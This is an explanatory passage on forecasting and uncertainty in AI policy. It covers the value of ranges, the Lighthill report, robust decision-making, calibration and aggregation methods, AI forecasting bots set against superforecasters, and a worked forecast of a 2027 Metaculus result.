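Officials and advisers have good reasons to give precise estimates even when outcomes are uncertain. In a story that Manski calls perhaps apocryphal, an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, recalls a former director of the Budget Office telling him that Congress would be very unhappy with official estimates that expressed uncertainty. He also cites an older observation that statistical agencies feared losing funding if they admitted errors. Advisers may quickly lose a client by giving a wide range, and they may have left the job before anyone discovers that a precise number was wrong.

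Manski thinks false certainty is useful in at most a few situations, though it might simplify decisions or give opposing politicians a number they can all accept. A shared number lets Democrats and Republicans argue about the same budget, but only until one side notices how fragile the number is. He recommends that the Congressional Budget Office publish a low and a high estimate for each law. Climate scientists already report uncertainty in detail, so the incentives to claim certainty can be overcome.

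Manski finds little evidence for advisers' frequent claim that the public can't cope with uncertainty, and experiments mostly support him. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure alone, such as one for unemployment, and others read the same figure with a range or a verbal warning that it might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, mostly because of the verbal warnings.

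*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which people preferred advisers who seemed confident but did not rate advisers lower for giving ranges or probabilities. An official can therefore say firmly that the chance is between 1% and 10%, and lose less credibility than if she sounded unsure of herself.

These results may not carry over to forecasts of extinction. The BBC's readers saw ordinary statistics with fairly narrow ranges, whereas a range as wide as "between 0.1% and 12%" could sound like an admission that the expert knows nothing. Unlike a minister, the participants also had no budget to defend. A minister may handle a range well and still ask for a single number because she needs one to persuade her colleagues.

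### The Lighthill report

A confident judgement that AI will fail can also do damage. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked James Lighthill to assess the field. Lighthill was a mathematician who worked on fluid dynamics and had no stake in AI. His report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, appeared in 1973.

Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mostly of building robots. He saw some value in the first two and very little in the third. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The Council then cut its support, and for years only a few British universities did much AI research. In 1983 the government resumed large-scale funding through the Alvey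 programme, largely in response to Japan's plans for advanced computers.

Much of Lighthill's assessment was accurate. Researchers had promised too much, as Herbert Simon's prediction shows, and the explosion of possibilities was a real obstacle. The Council had also worried about quarrels among AI researchers in Edinburgh, so his report may have justified cuts that some officials already wanted. But the report couldn't support a confident view of what the field might achieve over the following decades.

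The threshold rule shows why being mostly right about the obstacles wasn't enough. If a research programme costs 1% of what its success would be worth, it deserves funding unless its chance of success is below 1%, so someone who is 95% sure it will fail should still fund it. The Council had other projects to fund and couldn't support every unlikely one, but it could have kept a small programme going. Research teams take years to rebuild after their members leave, so a complete cut is much harder to reverse than a partial one.

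### Policies that depend less on forecasts

Sarma and colleagues suggest preparing for several possible futures instead of planning around one date. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. But any plan depends on some assumptions, and each way of reducing the need for forecasts has its own weakness.

A government can decide in advance what it will do when AI systems reach a measured level of capability. Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for rethinking a policy: AI completes software projects that take people several weeks, or it automates more than half of AI research. Checking whether a trigger has been reached is easier than predicting when it will be. Sarma and colleagues would choose a different kind of trigger for each policy. They think rules on dangerous biology should depend on what a system can do,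 even before its release, while help for displaced workers can depend on actual job losses.

Triggers fail when the measurement is wrong or late. Companies can tune a system to a test, as Meta did when it entered a special version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking. Tests also become less useful over time. The best models' scores on MMLU, the exam benchmark from the XPT, were soon so close that the test could barely separate them. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual checks. Responses also take time to build, so a government that starts designing unemployment insurance after mass layoffs have begun will be too late for the first workers who need it.

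Robust decision-making means choosing a policy that does tolerably well in every plausible future. One version compares the policies' regrets. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. The costs below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Cost if the danger is low | Cost if the danger is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
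| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Test and monitor AI systems | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| Limit AI development | 45 | 10 | 45 |

Testing and monitoring has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of high danger is between about 8% and 57%, so people who put that chance at 10% and at 50% can support the same policy. Someone who is sure the chance is 2% won't support it, and the policy's robustness is not a reason for her to do so.

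The method's weakness is that its result depends on which futures are listed. Suppose an adviser adds a catastrophe that would cost $10,000 billion if the government did nothing, $4,000 billion with testing, and $1,000 billion with limits. Limiting development then has the smallest maximum regret, even if the chance of that catastrophe is one in a billion. An opponent could reverse the result by adding a future in which limits prevent a cure for cancer. The method doesn't use probabilities, but somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which is much like judging their probabilities. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to an extreme disaster.

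Reversible steps limit the harm from a wrong forecast. A government might let a rule expire after two years unless legislators renew it, or a company might release a model to a few customers first. Both can then change course as evidence arrives. But a formally reversible step can become permanent in practice, because companies that have paid to comply with a rule may lobby to keep it as a barrier to new rivals. Some choices can't be made in stages. Once a company has published a model's parameters, it can't recall the copies. Small steps may also be too weak for a danger that arrives quickly.

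Better monitoring makes all these policies more effective. Sarma and colleagues want governments to pay for independent tests and want companies to track how much of their research is done by AI. Companies have reason to keep that share secret, because a high figure might bring regulation and a low one might discourage investors. Even METR's report on Anthropic was published without much of its evidence. Monitoring also fails if nobody has the authority to act on the results, or if additional reports make officials more confident without teaching them much.

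Sarma and colleagues concede that if human-level AI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. Building institutions that work under any forecast takes years, so even this strategy depends on the shortest forecasts being wrong.

### What the main positions of 2026 assume

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes closest to avoiding a single forecast. It treats slower, steady and faster progress up to 2030 as plausible and makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. The example of waiting a year puts numbers on the same trade-off. This caution is reasonable given how poorly forecasts have done, but people can cite the report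 to support either acting or waiting.

Dario Amodei's case for slowing down depends much more on a forecast of speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Embedded evaluators would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. A coordinated slowdown has large downsides and makes sense mainly if he is right about the speed or the danger. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, which supports him on speed, though the range is wide, and is much weaker evidence about the danger. AI did not write 90% of code by the date Amodei had predicted, and his company might benefit if its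 rivals slowed down too.

The US administration has refused to slow AI down and has published no probability that would explain why. Axios reported in September 2026 that President Trump had rejected guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month, he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press. The refusal could rest on a low estimate of the danger, but it could equally rest on a high estimate of the harm from slowing down, for example if China took the lead, or on a belief that the government could still step in later. These are different forecasts, and evidence against one wouldn't count against the others.

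The belief that there will be time to step in later is the easiest of these to test, because stepping in requires officials to notice a danger early. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The auditors could give that early warning, but NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

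## Methods that improve calibration

Much of the evidence on how to improve forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others ran from 2011 to 2015 as part of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections, treaties and wars, mostly within the next year. The organisers randomly assigned many of them to different conditions to test what made forecasts more accurate.

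### Training, teams and selection

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, tested a course that took less than an hour. It taught forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to review their mistakes. Over four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% lower, and therefore more accurate, than those of untrained ones. The researchers could not tell which parts of the course helped.

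Teams made a larger difference. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that people who forecast in teams were 23% more accurate in the first year than people who forecast alone. The organisers then put roughly the best 2% of forecasters into teams together and called them superforecasters. In the second year they became about 50% more accurate. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average, so they had real skill, and good teammates probably added to it.

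Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites another of the project's results, from a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues. Superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, which is a measure of discrimination rather than calibration.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examines overconfidence across three years of the tournament. Forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, mostly on the forecasts they were surest of. Training reduced overconfidence and teamwork improved accuracy, but the two together reduced overconfidence only slightly because little was left to remove.

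In a live tournament, volunteers' accuracy rose as new information came in, and their confidence rose at about the same rate. Oskamp's psychologists and Slovic's handicappers, by contrast, became more confident without becoming more accurate. One likely reason is that the passage of time is informative in a live tournament. For example, a treaty that is still unsigned a week before the deadline is unlikely to be signed in time. The volunteers also received scores and could revise their forecasts.

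### Combining forecasts

Suppose five people forecast an AI system's score on a test as 40%, 52%, 58%, 65% and 90%, and the actual score is 60%. The forecasts miss by 13 points on average, but the median, 58%, misses by two. Some forecasts were too low and others too high, and the median is little affected by how far off the extreme ones are.

If all five forecasters had started from an outdated leaderboard that lowered every forecast by 15 points, the median would have fallen to 43% and missed by 17 points. Adding a hundred more people who read the same leaderboard would not correct this error.

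Adding weak forecasters can make a combined forecast worse. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete with each other and with ten professional forecasters. A head-to-head score of zero means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten good bots scored about −2, and larger teams did clearly worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the same pattern the following season, when a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

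The average of several forecasts can also be too close to 50%, so some forecasters move it towards 0 or 1. Suppose three people start at even odds on an event. Each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, so each says 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 7/3 three times, giving about 12.7 to one, or 93%. The usual adjustment raises the odds of the average to a power. A power of three gives the right answer here, and a power of two would give 84%. The Good Judgment Project used adjustments of this kind.

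If the three people had all read the same article, their 70% forecast would already be correct, and raising it to 93% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26. AI forecasters share so much of their evidence that an adjustment tuned on forecasts about elections and treaties may be too strong for them.

The usual adjustment can also move a forecast in the wrong direction when the event was initially unlikely. Suppose three people start at 10%, and each finds independent evidence that raises the probability to 20%. Someone who knew all three facts would say 56%. Cubing the odds of the average gives 1.5%, because the formula treats every probability below 50% as evidence against the event. This error matters for forecasts of surprising AI milestones, which often begin with low probabilities.

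Averaging the endpoints of two forecasters' ranges can produce a range that both think unlikely. If one expects a score of 20% to 30% and the other expects 60% to 70%, the result is 40% to 50%. Metaculus instead averages the full probability distributions. If both ranges are 80% intervals, the combined 80% interval is about 22% to 68%, which preserves the disagreement.

### Correcting forecasts from past results

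A forecaster with a long enough record can use it to correct her probabilities statistically. Suppose she gave 100 events a 90% chance, and 75 happened, and gave another 100 events a 10% chance, and 25 happened. For the first group, her odds were nine to one but should have been three to one. Taking the square root of her odds corrects both groups. The same rule would change a future forecast of 80% to 67% and one of 99% to 91%, and would leave 50% unchanged. Her Brier score on the old forecasts improves from 0.21 to 0.1875.

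The general method, called logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, fits this kind of rule to past forecasts. It cannot improve discrimination, because the forecasts stay in the same order. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Some bot makers make a cruder correction by capping their bots' most extreme probabilities. Of the 15 best winners in a fall 2025 tournament, 47% did so, compared with 29% of the bottom half of winners. This is only a correlation, but a cap limits the scoring penalty when a bot misreads a question and gives a near-certain wrong answer.

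The record of past AI forecasts may call for shifting new ones in one direction. Suppose forecasters gave a 30% chance to each of many AI milestones and half of them happened. Multiplying the odds by 7/3 turns 30% into 50%, which matches the share that happened. If progress then slows and only 30% of similar milestones happen, the corrected forecasts will be 20 points too high.

Another danger is correcting forecasts twice. Forecasters who have read about their misses may raise their own estimates to 50%, and a correction learned from their earlier forecasts would then raise them to 70%. For example, a correction learned from Todd's early forecasts would probably be too strong for the ones he made after fixing his main mistakes.

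Experts disagree about how to interpret forecasters' underestimates since 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which is based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. Some treat the underestimates as one large correlated miss and expect later forecasts to do better. Others suspect that forecasters' usual method, starting from how often similar things happened before and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI. The first group would apply a small correction, while the second might have to change its forecasting method.

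### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast many events about as well as good human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. The institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for the comparison between this system and the superforecasters, which means that the test found no significant difference between them but did not show that they are equal.

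Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, had objected to the comparison months earlier. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems were answering different questions, so the comparison relied on statistical adjustments for difficulty. Many questions were about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. Good Judgment also quotes a forecaster who warned that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the benchmark by chance.

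After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, although the original project had shown that teams do better. Good Judgment also asked whether AI systems were mostly copying prediction market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objections are reasonable.

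*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market prices given in the questions. Of these sets, 442 did significantly worse than submitting the price unchanged, and none did demonstrably better after adjusting for the number of tests. On ForecastBench's scale, where answering 50% every time scores 50, the organisers' own basic AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

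The analysis has not been peer reviewed, but its code is public. It weakens Good Judgment's case as well as the Institute's, because the 39 superforecasters also saw market prices. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest to beating those prices.

Metaculus avoids outdated comparisons by having professional forecasters answer some of the bots' questions each season. For yes/no questions, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

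| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026 the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935. These two numbers imply a standard error of about three points, so the true gap could have been six points in either direction. Wilson also ranked the professionals and bots individually, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

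AI systems have also done well in open competition. Hindustan Times reports that in September they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which hundreds of people and bots had entered. With so many entrants, a single cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company writes that the systems' main advantage is their ability to work out historical frequencies for almost every part of a question, though they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

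### Learning from an AI's uncertainty

People can also use AI to improve their own forecasts. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. This result doesn't show whether people become better calibrated when they forecast without the assistant.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested this in the experiment where 300 novices judged blood cells. Participants first made 100 judgements with the correct answers shown, then another 100 in which they saw an AI's prediction after each judgement. The AI was right about 94% of the time, and each of three groups saw its predictions in a different form. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, more than 80% of which were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only "blast"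 or "not blast".

Participants then judged new cells without the AI. Miscalibration fell only among those who had seen the cautious probabilities, from 0.063 to 0.041. Their discrimination improved no more than the other groups' did. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, they seem to have become less certain in general without learning which cells warranted more certainty.

The best-calibrated display didn't help the novices because the AI's confidence was suited to its own accuracy, which was higher than theirs. Confidence of 97% is reasonable for a system that is right 94% of the time, but it is a poor guide for someone who is right 70% of the time. The experiment was limited to one session and a task whose answers were already known.

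### Long-range questions about AI

Nobody has shown that any of these methods improves long-range forecasts about AI. The blood-cell experiment didn't involve forecasting. Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions resolved within a year, and those in Metaculus's spring tournament within about five months. Some of the tournament questions concerned AI, but the published scores combine them with questions about politics, business and sport.

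AI systems will answer questions about the distant future. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, describes a livestream in which he and a Metaculus employee asked whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Nobody has checked how accurate such answers are, though they may look reliable when they are quick and detailed.

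The little evidence on forecasts of AI progress is discouraging. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, not long before OpenAI announced its still unverified Navier–Stokes proof. The Institute's staff said that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the forecaster then raises all its estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

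AI systems have also struggled with the conditional forecasts that policy decisions require. When the Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### A worked forecast

Near-term benchmark questions are better suited to these methods because the forecaster will soon learn whether she was right. Suppose she is forecasting whether the bot team will beat the professionals in Metaculus's summer 2027 tournament, which means scoring above zero. If Metaculus doesn't publish that comparison, her forecast doesn't count. The past scores below are real, but the weights, the spreads and the 20% chance that the model is wrong are illustrative judgements.

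She starts with a base rate. The bots have won none of six seasons. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, which gives one in eight, or 12.5%. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers, 40% of the 15 best winners calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. But this base rate gives the bots of 2024 as much weight as those of 2026, so she also needs to consider trends.

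| Assumption | Expected score in summer 2027 | Chance of a score above zero | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain on the average of the last two seasons | −1 | 44% | 45% |
| The gain since the third quarter of 2024 continues (about 5.5 points a year) | +5 | 76% | 45% |
| The gain since the second quarter of 2025 continues (about 17 points a year) | +17 | 99% | 10% |

The chances assume a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 points. The typical change between seasons has been 9.4 points, or 4.7 without the spring 2026 jump, so 7 is a compromise. The fastest trend gets little weight because much of that jump was bots catching up with people, and luck limits how far anyone can pull ahead. The weighted chance is 64%.

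Extrapolating trends has worked reasonably well on this kind of question. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated a trend to project parity on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The July announcement came four months before the central date. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027, which is closer to the table's second row than to its first.

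Before settling on 64%, she lists what she doesn't know, a step that reduced overconfidence in the trivia experiments. Her list includes how good the unreleased models will be, whether the strongest companies will enter, which questions Metaculus will choose, and how much the professionals will rely on AI. Better models would help the bots, but professionals who use the same models would narrow the gap again. She therefore has no clear reason to raise or lower the forecast, but she has good reason to doubt the trends.

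She gives a 20% chance that the trends are a poor guide. If they are, she puts the bots' chance of winning at 40%, roughly halfway between the base rate and the trend forecast. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 59%.

For the score, she combines the distributions for the three trends with a wider one for the case where the trends are misleading, which gives an 80% interval from about −9 to +14. She then checks this interval against past changes in the score, which fell by about 9 points between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, then rose by about 20 by the summer of 2026. Another such fall would be at the bottom of her interval and another such rise would be well above it, so she widens the interval to between −10 and +20.

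Last, she sets a date to revise the forecast. Metaculus published its spring 2026 results in September, so she chooses September 2027, when the spring 2027 results should be available. She also decides in advance how much those results should change her forecast. With the same spread of 7 points, even a spring score of +8 would be less than twice as likely under a continued two-year trend as under no further gains, so one good season for the bots should raise her forecast only a little.
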